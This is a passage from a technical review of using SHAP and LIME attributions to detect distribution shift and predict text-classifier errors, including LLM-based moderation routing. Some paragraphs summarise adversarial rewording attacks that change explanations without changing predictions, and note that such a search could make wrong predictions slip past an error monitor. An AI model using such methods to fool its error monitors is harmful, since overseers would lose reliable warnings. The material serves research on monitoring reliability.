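2. Compute SHAP values for old data that $f$ was not trained on, and for the new data.
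3. Mark each list of SHAP values "old" or "new", and train a second classifier, here a logistic regression, to predict the mark.
4. Measure the second classifier's AUROC on lists it has not seen.

An AUROC near 0.5 means that the second classifier can't tell the two sets apart, so $f$ appears to treat the new data like the old. A higher value signals a change. The second classifier's training labels need no manual annotation because they only record whether each example is old or new. They don't record whether $f$'s predictions are wrong, so the second classifier doesn't learn to predict errors.

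The logistic regression's coefficients also suggest which features contribute to a change. For a model trained on 2014 census records from California, the detector found the largest change in 2018 records from Puerto Rico, and place of birth contributed most to it.

When a feature the model ignores changes, a test on the raw inputs raises a false alarm, but a test on the SHAP values does not, because that feature's SHAP value stays at zero. SHAP values can also reveal changes in how features combine. In one experiment, two features became slightly correlated (0.2) while the distribution of each stayed the same. Tests on each feature separately found no change, but the same tests on the SHAP values of a model that multiplies the features found a clear one.

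The gain is smaller for a linear model with independent features. SHAP values are then just shifted and rescaled inputs, as they are for X-MAP's logistic regression, so they differ from the inputs only in leaving out features with zero weight.

### Different attributions, identical predictions

Comparing attributions can in principle detect any change that comparing predictions can. Because of local accuracy, the distribution of predictions cannot change unless the distribution of attributions changes too. Mougan and colleagues give an example in which the distribution of attributions changes but the distribution of predictions does not.

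Let the model be $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In the old data, $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is uniform between 1 and 2. In the new data, the two ranges are swapped. The sum has the same distribution in both cases, a triangle from 1 to 3 with its peak at 2, so a test on the predictions does not detect the shift.

The old averages are 0.5 and 1.5, and the SHAP values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = x_1 - 0.5, \qquad \phi_2 = x_2 - 1.5.$$

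| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old example | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.9 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| New example | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.9 | +1.1 | −1.2 |

In the old data, both attributions always lie between −0.5 and 0.5. In the new data, $\phi_1$ lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and $\phi_2$ between −1.5 and −0.5. The old and new ranges don't overlap, so the detector reaches an AUROC of 1. This result depends on keeping the old averages as the reference. If someone recomputed the averages from the new data, the attributions would again lie between −0.5 and 0.5, as they did in the old data.

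The example also shows that attributions can change without the model making more errors. If the true value is still $x_1 + x_2$ plus the same random noise, the model is exactly as accurate on the new data as on the old, although the detector signals the largest possible change. Something similar could happen with text if a review classifier gives "excellent" and "superb" the same weight and reviewers switch from one word to the other. The attributions would move to the new word, but every score would stay the same.

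### Why a change need not mean more errors

Attributions depend on the inputs and the model, whereas the error rate also depends on the true labels. A shift can make a model more accurate, and *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) allows for shifts that reduce a model's loss. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of short reviews and 80% of long ones. If the share of short reviews rises from 50% to 80%, its error rate falls from 12.5% to 8%. A detector based on attributions may well still raise an alarm, because short texts tend to have fewer and larger attributions.

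Errors can also increase with no change in the attributions. If a website tightens its rules on insults, some comments that used to be acceptable now count as toxic. The classifier gives the same comments the same predictions and attributions as before, but more of the predictions are wrong. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot find such changes without new labels. According to Decker and colleagues, other researchers have proved that no method can estimate performance without labels if any kind of shift is possible. Estimating performance without labels therefore requires an assumption, such as that the model's probabilities are still accurate on the new data.

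In the abstract of their 2022 paper, Mougan and colleagues called explanation shift a potentially better indicator of changes in predictive performance than existing measures of shift. But by 2023 they wrote that the method cannot predict a loss of performance.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), a doctoral thesis by the lead author of both papers, includes a direct test on eight tabular datasets with numerical targets. For each feature in turn, Mougan Navarro sorted the data by that feature, trained a model on the middle third and applied it to all the data, so that the inputs moved gradually away from the training data. The table shows how far each monitoring signal was from the model's true error on the outer thirds, after rescaling both. Lower is better, and as a rough guide, two unrelated signals would differ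 by about 1.1.

| Base model | Explanation shift | Test on inputs | Model uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Poisson regression | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Decision tree | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The test on inputs is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares a feature's distribution in two samples without using the model. Explanation shift never tracks the error more closely than this test does. Uncertainty is the best signal for five of the six models. Mougan Navarro measured it by retraining the model on random resamples of its data and checking how much the predictions varied.

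Explanation shift did better at measuring the size of a shift, which was its original purpose. When Mougan Navarro gradually increased the correlation between two features, explanation shift tracked the increase almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), while the test on inputs missed it (0.01). But comparing only the predictions worked nearly as well (0.97). On real census data, as the share of people from a new ethnic group gradually grew, the test on inputs did as well as explanation shift.

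Cruder summaries of attributions can miss a drop in performance, or change substantially when performance barely drops. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added noise to tabular data and checked whether the features with the largest average SHAP values stayed the same. On artificial data, a random forest's AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.85, yet its top five features and their order did not change. On consumer spending data, a different kind of noise left only two of the top ten features in their old places, but AUROC fell by less than 0.01. Rankings discard most of the information that Mougan and colleagues' detector uses, so the detector might have detected the first change. It would probably have reacted to the second as well, even though AUROC barely fell.

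### An open question for text

All these monitoring results come from tabular data. The 2022 and 2023 papers describe the use of explanation shift on language as an open question, and Mougan Navarro says the same in 2025, naming transformer models in particular. No later study appears to have tested explanation shift on text.

One obstacle is that the detector needs a fixed list of features, and texts, unlike tables, don't have one. *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar limit in commercial drift detectors, which assume structured inputs and single-number outputs. Adding up attributions by part of speech, as Ye and Durrett did, would produce suitable lists.

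Removing words also creates a distribution shift. Rychener et al. (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, trained a random forest to distinguish altered texts from intact ones by their embeddings. Texts with missing words were much easier to recognise than texts with a missing sentence, on Wikipedia articles, news, product reviews and Reddit comments alike. LIME and SHAP scores for words therefore depend partly on how the classifier handles texts with missing words, which may change from one source to another even if its handling of intact texts does not.

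A useful test on text would need labeled examples from several new sources, including some where the classifier's accuracy falls and some where it doesn't. It would check whether accuracy falls most on the sources where attributions change most, and whether attributions predict the fall better than the classifier's average confidence does. A high AUROC for telling sources apart would prove little, because almost any features can separate encyclopedia articles from quiz questions.

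The amount of computation is a further problem. The tabular experiments mostly use a fast version of SHAP that works only for decision trees. Comparing 1,000 old texts with 1,000 new ones would take about a million queries at the 512 per input that Ye and Durrett needed for sentence pairs. Labelling 100 of the new texts would measure accuracy directly, to within about six percentage points for a classifier that is right 90% of the time.

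## Why the signal is limited: overlap with confidence and unstable attributions

On ordinary text, attributions have rarely improved error prediction by more than a point or two. This is partly because they repeat some of the information in the classifier's confidence, which an error predictor can get with a single query, and because they often change when nothing relevant to the prediction has changed.

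### Predicting confidence from attributions

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, tested how well attributions predict a classifier's confidence. They called the test "confidence indication" and considered a low error in predicting confidence good, since an explanation should reveal whether the classifier was sure. But if an error predictor already has the classifier's confidence as an input, a low error on this test suggests that the attributions are redundant.

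They tested BERT, a convolutional network and an LSTM, all since superseded, on sentence pairs (e-SNLI), film reviews and tweets. For each text, they computed every word's attribution for each class, subtracted the other classes' attributions from those for the predicted class, and summed the differences over the words. A logistic regression then predicted the classifier's confidence from these sums, and the score was the average distance between predicted and actual confidence.

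BERT is nearly always very confident, so a regression that only guesses the average does well. On tweets, random scores in place of attributions gave an error of 0.092, compared with 0.084 for LIME and 0.073 for Shapley sampling, which estimates Shapley values from random word orders. Atanasova and colleagues therefore repeated the test after duplicating low-confidence training examples until all levels of confidence were equally common. The errors were then:

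| Classifier | Film reviews: Shapley sampling | Film reviews: LIME | Tweets: Shapley sampling | Tweets: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.120 | 0.184 | 0.169 | 0.232 |
| Convolutional network | 0.085 | 0.156 | 0.148 | 0.202 |
| LSTM | 0.160 | 0.209 | 0.147 | 0.218 |

Random scores gave 0.260 on tweets and 0.160 on film reviews. On sentence pairs they gave 0.276, while Shapley sampling gave between 0.131 and 0.158.

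A mistake in the study's table probably explains why LIME seems to do worse than random for BERT on film reviews. The table has one row of random results, printed above the BERT figures. For film reviews, that row almost exactly matches the weakest methods on the convolutional network and differs from everything in the BERT block. If the row belongs to the convolutional network, LIME's score of 0.156 on that network is hardly better than random. The reviews average 835 words, which may be too many for LIME to score reliably.

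Shapley sampling has an advantage in this test by construction. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability of the predicted class $k$, let $p_k(\varnothing)$ be its probability when all the words are missing, and let there be $K$ classes. By local accuracy, the attributions for each class add up to the change in that class's probability. Subtracting the average attribution for the other classes and summing over the words gives

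$$\sum_i \Big(\phi_{i,k} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \ne k}\phi_{i,c}\Big) = \frac{K}{K-1}\,\big[p_k(x) - p_k(\varnothing)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the confidence, shifted and rescaled. This holds even with sampling, because the changes along any one order of the words add up to the total change. The remaining error probably comes from other parts of the procedure. For example, the shift differs from class to class, and the attributions may explain raw scores instead of probabilities. LIME's attributions need not add up in this way, and its errors are higher throughout the table.

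A gradient method in the same study supports this reading. It multiplies each number in a word's embedding by its gradient, then reduces the results to one score per word. Averaging the results keeps their signs, so the word scores can still add up to something close to the classifier's output, whereas taking their length as a vector discards the signs. For the convolutional network on film reviews, the error in predicting confidence was 0.071 with averaging and 0.160 with vector length. But a method can reveal confidence and still misidentify the important words. When Atanasova and colleagues masked the words of tweets in order of attribution, the network's mean performance was 64 with averaging and 36 with vector length, where lower is better.

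The test reduces each text to one to three sums, so it can't show whether the pattern of attributions across words also overlaps with confidence. In the invented bridge and chapel questions, the totals were nearly equal and only the proper noun's share differed. A high error in the test also doesn't show that an explanation method is useful, since random scores overlap least with confidence and can't predict the classifier's mistakes. Atanasova and colleagues did not check whether attributions predict which answers are wrong.

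### Training attributions and confidence together

Li, Hu and Chen (2022), in *Calibration Meets Explanation*, start from the same intuition, that a classifier with no strong evidence for any class should not be confident. They build it into training. In each batch, their method compares every misclassified example $i$ with every correctly classified example $j$, and adds the penalty

$$\max(0,\; t_i - t_j)^2, \qquad t_i = c_i\,\lVert a_i \rVert_2,$$

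where $c_i$ is the classifier's confidence and $a_i$ is the list of attributions. These come from attention weights multiplied by their gradients.

Suppose a misclassified example has a confidence of 0.9 and attributions of length 0.5, so that $t_i = 0.45$, while a correct one has 0.8 and 0.4, so that $t_j = 0.32$. The penalty is $0.13^2$, or about 0.017. Training can remove it either by shrinking the first example's attributions or by keeping them fixed and lowering that example's confidence to 0.64. A penalty on confidence alone might therefore work just as well, but the main results don't include one. The method also rescales the attributions within each text to sum to 1, so their length measures how concentrated they are, not how large.

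Li and colleagues measure the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. They also report results after temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant chosen to improve calibration. For RoBERTa, the errors in percentage points were:

| Test data | Ordinary training | With penalty | Ordinary training, scaled | With penalty, scaled |
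|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (familiar) | 1.93 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| QQP (familiar) | 2.33 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| SWAG (familiar) | 1.76 | 1.24 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| MNLI (new source) | 3.62 | 1.57 | 1.46 | 1.01 |
| TPPDB (new source) | 9.55 | 9.26 | 7.86 | 1.71 |
| HellaSWAG (new source) | 11.93 | 9.01 | 11.22 | 1.44 |

Before scaling, the penalty helps on all six datasets, but only barely on TPPDB, a set of Twitter paraphrases. A rival method that augments the training data reached 3.94 on TPPDB and 2.40 on HellaSWAG. After scaling, the penalty looks much better on these two datasets and slightly worse than ordinary training on QQP.

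The large drops in error after scaling are suspicious. On SWAG the error was only 1.24 before scaling, so a constant chosen on SWAG should be close to 1 and should barely change the error on HellaSWAG. The fall from 9.01 to 1.44 suggests that Li and colleagues chose the constant on HellaSWAG examples. The figures for ordinary training come from earlier work, which may not have done the same.

Even a real improvement in calibration does not necessarily help an error predictor, which only has to rank right answers above wrong ones. With two labels, as in TPPDB, temperature scaling does not change how confidence ranks the answers, so the fall in calibration error from 9.26 to 1.71 leaves the AUROC unchanged. Li and colleagues did not train an error predictor, and they omitted a comparison with Ye and Durrett's because of the computation it needs. If their penalty works as intended, it ties attributions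 more closely to confidence, so an error predictor would gain less from using both.

### Rankings that change while the prediction stays the same

LIME deletes words at random, so two runs on the same text give different attributions. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) compared LIME explanations from 1,000 to 7,000 samples with those from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% for tweets of about 11 words, 84% for descriptions of medical symptoms of about 29 words, and 71.5% for film reviews of about 230 words.

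They then built XAIFooler, a program that searches for small rewordings that change LIME's explanation but not the classifier's prediction. It may replace up to a tenth of the words, or three in a short text, and it leaves the most influential words alone. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but the word "joint", from "joint pain", fell from third to eleventh in LIME's explanation.

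The table shows the share of LIME's top words that stayed at the top for a RoBERTa classifier. The middle column shows results for a control that replaces random words with similar ones.

| Texts | Top words compared | LIME run again | Random rewording | XAIFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5 | 82% | 78% | 72% |
| Symptoms | 3 | 76% | 77% | 67% |
| Tweets | 2 | 93% | 79% | 78% |

On film reviews and symptom descriptions, most of the change in LIME's explanations happens without any rewording. Rerunning LIME on the same film review displaces 18% of the top five words, and XAIFooler's search for rewordings raises this to 28%.

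How unstable LIME looks depends heavily on how one compares two rankings. *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates* (2024) warns that a poor measure can overstate or understate the instability. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025), Burger, Walter and colleagues counted an attack on a tweet's explanation as successful if it pushed the similarity below 50%. Every attack succeeded when they measured similarity with Kendall's tau, which is sensitive to any change of order, but none succeeded with a version of the Jaccard index that gives more weight to the top words.

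An error predictor may be less sensitive than these rankings suggest, because it can first sum attributions over groups of words. In an example about heartburn from the 2025 study, an attack changes "vomit" to "puked" and "lot" to "lots". The similarity of the two explanations, measured by Kendall's tau, is 0.10. The attribution of "eat" falls by 44%, from 0.59 to 0.33, but the total for "eat", "choking" and "vomit" or "puked" falls by only 15%, from 1.20 to 1.02. Summing by part of speech, as Ye and Durrett do, would similarly reduce much of the change.

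Attributions computed from a model's internals are unstable too. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) attacked gradient methods and attention weights by swapping words for near neighbours. In one news story they changed "location" to "places", "romania" to "rumania" and "rumsfeld" to "clinton", a different person. The classifier's confidence in the topic fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new attributions was −0.07. The swaps also worked, less strongly, on classifiers and attribution methods other than those the attack was built for. They also compiled fixed lists of replacements that disturb explanations without any queries to the classifier.

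These attacks are designed to change an explanation, and none is designed to fool an error predictor. But someone could use the same search to make a wrong prediction pass as a right one, with the error predictor's score as the target.

### Same predictions, different attributions

Retraining a classifier can change its attributions even when its predictions stay the same. Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting values of the layers on top of the same pretrained language model. They compared attributions only on texts where the two classifiers made the same prediction, which were the vast majority.

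For each text, Zafar and colleagues took the quarter of the words with the highest attributions from each of the two classifiers. They divided the number of words in both sets by the number in at least one. With Kernel SHAP, the result averaged 65% over four datasets and four language models, so the two sets shared about 79% of their words. The lowest result was 50%, for RoBERTa on film reviews, where the sets shared two thirds. Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, since Kernel SHAP would also vary between two runs on the same classifier.

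SHAP did pass a second test that simple gradients failed. When one of the two classifiers had untrained top layers, the average overlap fell to 29% for Kernel SHAP. For simple gradients it was 69%, almost the same as the 68% between two trained classifiers. SHAP values therefore do respond to what a classifier has learned.

Zafar and colleagues suggest redundancy as one cause of the disagreement. If a review contains both "superb" and "masterly", either word is enough for a positive label, so one classifier may rely on the first and the other on the second. Both make the same mistakes, so this difference is unlikely to help predict errors. It could still make an error predictor less accurate when it is trained on one version of a classifier and applied to the next, even if the two versions make the same predictions.

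### The cost of noise to an error predictor

A simple model gives a sense of how much noise matters. Suppose one attribution feature has a bell-shaped distribution among right predictions and another among wrong ones. Both have variance $\sigma^2$, and their averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Random noise of variance $\tau^2$ leaves the averages in place but widens both curves, so they overlap more. The feature's AUROC is then

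$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2\,(1+\tau^2/\sigma^2)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 1$ and no noise, the AUROC is 0.76. If the noise is as large as the real variation, it falls to 0.69. Averaging four runs of LIME cuts the noise variance to a quarter and brings the AUROC back to 0.74, but at the 2,048 queries that Ye and Durrett used per question, this would take 8,192 queries.

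Averaging removes only sampling noise, which confidence doesn't have. Attributions can still change when someone rewords the text or retrains the classifier. Noise also harms the error predictor during training, because a forest with 163 features and 500 examples can easily pick a feature that separated correct predictions from errors by chance.

Burger and colleagues found that explanations of film reviews varied a great deal with fewer than about 4,000 samples, while 1,500 were enough for tweets. Question-and-passage inputs fall between the two in length, so Ye and Durrett's attributions probably contained some avoidable noise. It would be easy to test whether more samples would have widened LIME's lead, though the test would take more computation.

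### Instability as a warning sign

Variation in attributions might itself help predict errors. Predictions close to the boundary between two classes are more often wrong, and small changes to the text may shift the evidence for them. An error predictor could then use the amount of variation as a feature instead of treating it as noise.

Marjanović, Augenstein and Lioma (2024) come closest to examining this in *Investigating the Impact of Model Instability on Explanations and Uncertainty*. They tested five language models, the largest with a few hundred million parameters, on texts with seven kinds of added noise, including synonyms, typing errors, masked words and "l33t" spelling. They used four gradient-based attribution methods and left out LIME because its approximation would add uncertainty.

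They first asked whether explanations get worse when a model is unsure. They measured explanation quality by agreement with words that people had highlighted. They measured uncertainty by the spread of the output probabilities and, separately, by the spread after randomly switching off parts of the network (dropout). The table gives the range of correlations between uncertainty and agreement across all models and attribution methods.

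| Collection | Intact text: output | Intact text: dropout | With noisy text: output | With noisy text: dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | −0.21 to 0.12 | −0.37 to 0.04 | −0.15 to 0.00 | −0.38 to −0.07 |
| Tweets (SemEval) | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.18 to 0.25 | 0.12 to 0.17 | 0.12 to 0.17 |
| Hate speech (HateXplain) | 0.26 to 0.57 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.11 to 0.45 | 0.10 to 0.45 |

A negative correlation means that explanations matched people's choices less well when the model was unsure, as one would expect. The correlation was positive on tweets and hate speech. Marjanović and colleagues suggest that models trained on messy text may pick out the important words more precisely when they are uncertain. This matters for a method such as TOKI, which treats implausible explanations as a reason for distrust, because plausibility can rise as confidence falls. But the correlations cover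 only correct predictions, so they don't show how plausibility relates to errors, and only 62 film reviews have highlighted words.

Marjanović and colleagues tested the stability of attributions by altering 5% of the words and correlating the new attributions with the old. The kinds of noise that disturbed the attributions most also tended to lower accuracy most, while synonyms and typing errors had little effect on either. On film reviews, l33t spelling sharply reduced BERT's accuracy. It also disturbed the attributions but caused little or no rise in either measure of uncertainty, so here instability was a better sign of the lost accuracy than confidence was.

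This compares kinds of noise, each averaged over many texts. Marjanović and colleagues argue that instability could also flag single predictions, but they did not test whether wrong predictions have less stable attributions than right ones. Such a test would have to control for length, because LIME's explanations were least stable on the longest texts. It should also compare attribution stability with how much the classifier's confidence varies when a text is reworded. Measuring that variation over five rewordings takes five queries, whereas running LIME on them takes thousands. Detectors of altered text already use a similar sensitivity to changes in wording, though they look for tampering, not errors.

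### Unreliable probabilities on masked inputs

In November 2025, Decker and colleagues traced part of the instability to the probabilities that classifiers give for inputs with missing features. They measured how far these probabilities were from the true class frequencies at different levels of masking, with zero meaning a perfect match. For a vision transformer, the largest error was 0.262. Ordinary temperature scaling, which chooses its constant on intact inputs, raised it to 0.306.

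Their remedy, ReCalX, uses a different constant for each level of masking. If $z_k$ is the raw score for class $k$ and $S$ is the set of features that remain, the corrected probability is

$$p_k = \frac{\exp\!\big(z_k / T(S)\big)}{\sum_j \exp\!\big(z_j / T(S)\big)},$$

where $T(S)$ depends only on the share of features missing. Decker and colleagues fitted the constants on 200 labelled examples, each masked in ten ways per level. The vision transformer's largest error fell to 0.008. The correction never changes which class has the highest probability.

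It can still change the attributions. In the earlier "not good" example, the classifier gave "good" alone a probability of 0.9 and "not" alone 0.4. Suppose the classifier is overconfident on fragments, so that $T = 2$ whenever a word is missing and $T = 1$ for the full text. Those probabilities then become 0.75 and 0.45, while those for the full review and the empty text stay at 0.2 and 0.5. The Shapley value of "not" moves from −0.4 to −0.3, and that of "good" from +0.1 to 0. The misleading positive score for "good" disappears even though the prediction and confidence for the full review are unchanged.

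Decker and colleagues found that recalibration made explanations more stable for every image classifier they tested. When they slightly altered the input, the average change in attributions for the vision transformer fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for LIME and from 1.40 to 1.28 for Kernel SHAP. Recalibration also made the attributions better at identifying important features. On a dataset of electricity prices, retraining without the top three features identified after recalibration raised the loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the top three identified before it.

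The results above are for tables and images. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) also tested text. They replaced words in medical exam questions with a placeholder, which skewed the answers of the language model Llama-3.1-8B towards some options. Their correction, MCal, applies a linear transformation to the model's output scores. It learns to match the model's own answers to the intact questions, so it needs no true labels. Fitting a separate correction for each share of missing words reduced the skew further. However, their comparison of LIME and SHAP explanations before and after correction uses brain scans, not text.

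Neither group trained an error predictor on corrected attributions. Repeating Ye and Durrett's experiment with ReCalX would fill this gap and test their suspicion that SHAP trails LIME because it weights very short fragments so heavily. If unreliable probabilities on those fragments are the cause, the correction should help SHAP more than LIME.

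## Error predictors that do without LIME and SHAP

Most experiments so far have compared attributions with counts of word types or a single confidence score. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 use stronger inputs: the text itself, how improbable the text is under the base model, or several measures of uncertainty in the model's answer. All three approaches need far fewer queries than LIME or SHAP.

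### Word pairs and language models as error predictors

A company that runs one offensive-language filter in many cities may want to know where it works worst before paying anyone to label posts. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) train an error predictor on a classifier's mistakes in one city and apply it to the others. They estimate the classifier's accuracy in each city as the share of its predictions that the error predictor marks as correct. They compare the cities' ranking by estimated accuracy with their ranking by true accuracy, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

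One dataset contains about 14,000 tweets from 15 American cities, labelled offensive or not. The other contains 3,000 positive, neutral and negative Amazon reviews from each of 15 product categories. The base classifiers are RoBERTa, a linear model, GPT-4o-mini and LLaMa-3.1-8B, all since superseded.

The error predictors differ in how much of the text they use. The simplest is a logistic regression on weighted counts of word pairs, which are similar to bag-of-words features. It tests whether the words themselves predict errors, which the property counts in earlier experiments did not. A fine-tuned RoBERTa takes the text and the predicted label as input. Four language models get the same input, along with some examples of right and wrong predictions, and answer "correct" or "error". The table gives rank correlations averaged over the 15 possible training domains.

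| Method | Tweets by city | Reviews by category |
|---|---|---|
| Word pairs | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 0.42 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.64 | −0.02 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.31 | −0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini's confidence in its own labels | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Word pairs come second on reviews, but on tweets every predictor that takes the text as input beats them. Only LLaMa does reasonably well on both datasets. The gap between 0.35 and 0.39 means little, though, because two unrelated orderings of 14 domains have a correlation above 0.3 or below -0.3 more than a quarter of the time. Averaging over training domains removes only part of this noise, since the test domains are nearly the same each time.

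On single texts, however, the word-pair predictor is right about 82.5% of the classifiers' predictions for tweets and 73.4% for reviews, compared with 64.4% and 71.6% for LLaMa. But the base classifiers are right on about 81% of tweets and 70% of reviews, so a predictor that always answered "correct" would nearly match the word-pair predictor without being able to rank the cities. LLaMa ranks the cities well despite its lower accuracy on single texts. For example, if it estimated 60% for a city where the true accuracy is 78%, and 66% for one where it is 84%, both estimates would be far too low but in the right order. A good ranking of cities therefore doesn't show that a predictor can identify the wrong answers within a city. AUROC would have measured that ability, but Rammouz and colleagues report accuracy and F1.

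Because the tweets have only two labels, a language model's success on them may also reflect its own skill at recognising offensive language more than any knowledge of the base classifier. The model could still learn some of that classifier's weaknesses from the examples in the prompt. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline, the base classifier's average confidence.

### When the rankings fail

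Rammouz and colleagues attribute the poor results on reviews to the small differences between categories. The accuracies have a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points on reviews and 2.8 on tweets, so an error of a point or two in the estimates is enough to reorder the categories. A wrong order also does little harm when the differences are this small.

To test the explanation, they created artificial errors. They started with perfect predictions in one domain and added more errors in each later domain, which widened the gap between best and worst. The correlation rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.8. Rankings were more stable when they added errors only to texts the error predictor had flagged. They take this as evidence that a predictor must match the base classifier's real pattern of mistakes. That is surely true, but the test was bound to give this result because they put the errors where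 the predictor expected them.

The size of the differences can't be the whole explanation. Gemma was the best predictor on tweets but useless on reviews, while LLaMa still had a correlation of 0.39 on the same reviews, with the same narrow range.

### Surprise at the input

A language model may also reveal trouble before it answers. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, ask models whether a phrase is literal or figurative, and predict their errors from the probabilities they assign to the words of the sentence. Two of the measures are standard. The surprisal of word $w_i$ is

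$$s_i = -\log_2 P(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}),$$

so a word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its bets on the next word:

$$H_i = -\sum_w P(w \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\,\log_2 P(w \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

A third measure adds a penalty to surprisal when the model's bets are spread widely. The fourth, the contextual influence score, records how much a word helps the model predict the next one:

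$$c_i = \log_2 P(w_{i+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_i) - \log_2 P(w_{i+1} \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}).$$

If the model gives "bucket" a probability of 1/4 after "kicked the" but only 1/64 after "kicked", the score of "the" is −2 − (−6) = 4 bits. The score resembles an attribution because it measures the effect of removing a word, but the effect is on the next word's probability, not on the model's answer.

Mi and colleagues take the mean and maximum of each measure over the sentence and train a logistic regression or a small neural network on these eight features. A larger set adds features for the phrase in question, so someone must mark where it begins and ends. The table shows the neural network's F1 for detecting errors, averaged over five datasets of idioms, metaphors and metonymy (such as "Washington" for the American government). The baseline uses only the average log-probability of the words.

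| Base model | Log-probability | Sentence features | With phrase features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 81.9 | 80.6 | 78.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 87.0 | 84.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 75.2 | 72.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.0 | 59.0 | 62.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4 | 33.5 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 17.6 | 32.6 | 39.8 |

The gains come from models with at least 3 billion parameters, although the paper says the method helps smaller models most. For the three smallest models, the new features do slightly worse than the baseline.

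The highest and lowest F1 scores in this table are hard to interpret. If a model is wrong on a fraction $p$ of the inputs, a predictor that flags everything has an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$. For Llama-3.2-1B on one dataset, all three of the study's baselines score exactly 98.9 with both kinds of predictor, the score that flagging everything would give if the model were wrong 98% of the time. The high scores for small models therefore probably reflect how often they fail. Many baseline scores for the large models are zero. Mi and colleagues interpret these zeros as a lack of signal, but a predictor also scores zero if errors are rare and its output never crosses the threshold for flagging one. Its ranking of the inputs could still be useful. An F1 of 40 is not impressive by itself, since flagging everything achieves that when a quarter of the answers are wrong.

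They also removed one measure at a time from the sentence features. With the neural network, dropping the contextual influence score lowered F1 by 2.9 points on average over all models and datasets, and dropping entropy lowered it by 2.2. Dropping surprisal or its penalised version lowered it by only 0.7 and 1.1 points respectively, probably because the two largely duplicate each other. On one metonymy dataset, removing the influence score lowered F1 by 28.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B but raised it by 6.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. The influence score, which is the measure most like an attribution, helped most on average, but the effects vary so much that the order of the four measures could easily change on other data.

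### Deciding which posts need a human moderator

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, predict errors from the model's answer instead of from how it processes the input. Their base models decide whether a post breaks a rule, and an error predictor decides whether to accept that decision or send the post to a person. The base model must answer with a single digit: 0 for no, 1 for yes, 2 if the evidence is inconclusive and 3 if the rule is unclear. If it answers 2 or 3, the researchers ask again and allow only yes or no, but keep the original answer as a feature for the error predictor.

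The error predictor is a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. It uses three kinds of features:

- the probabilities of the possible answers, summarised by the highest probability, the gap between the top two, and the entropy;
- the confidence that the model reports when asked;
- two flags for missing evidence and for a gap in the rules.

The flags, called "uncertainty attribution indicators" in the paper, are unrelated to LIME and SHAP. They record a reason that the model outputs for its uncertainty, and they don't assign scores to words. They are useful for routing, because a post with missing evidence can go to a senior reviewer and an unclear rule can go to whoever writes the rules.

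The next table compares the AUROC of the error predictor with that of the best single measure of uncertainty. The texts come from a public moderation dataset from OpenAI, and the videos are short clips in 12 languages.

| Base model | Texts: best single measure | Texts: error predictor | Videos: best single measure | Videos: error predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.836 | 0.935 | 0.840 | 0.887 |
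| GPT-4o | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.850 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.911 | 0.917 | 0.849 | 0.842 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.822 | 0.876 | 0.752 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.857 | 0.898 | 0.674 | 0.694 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.828 | 0.863 | 0.625 | 0.664 |
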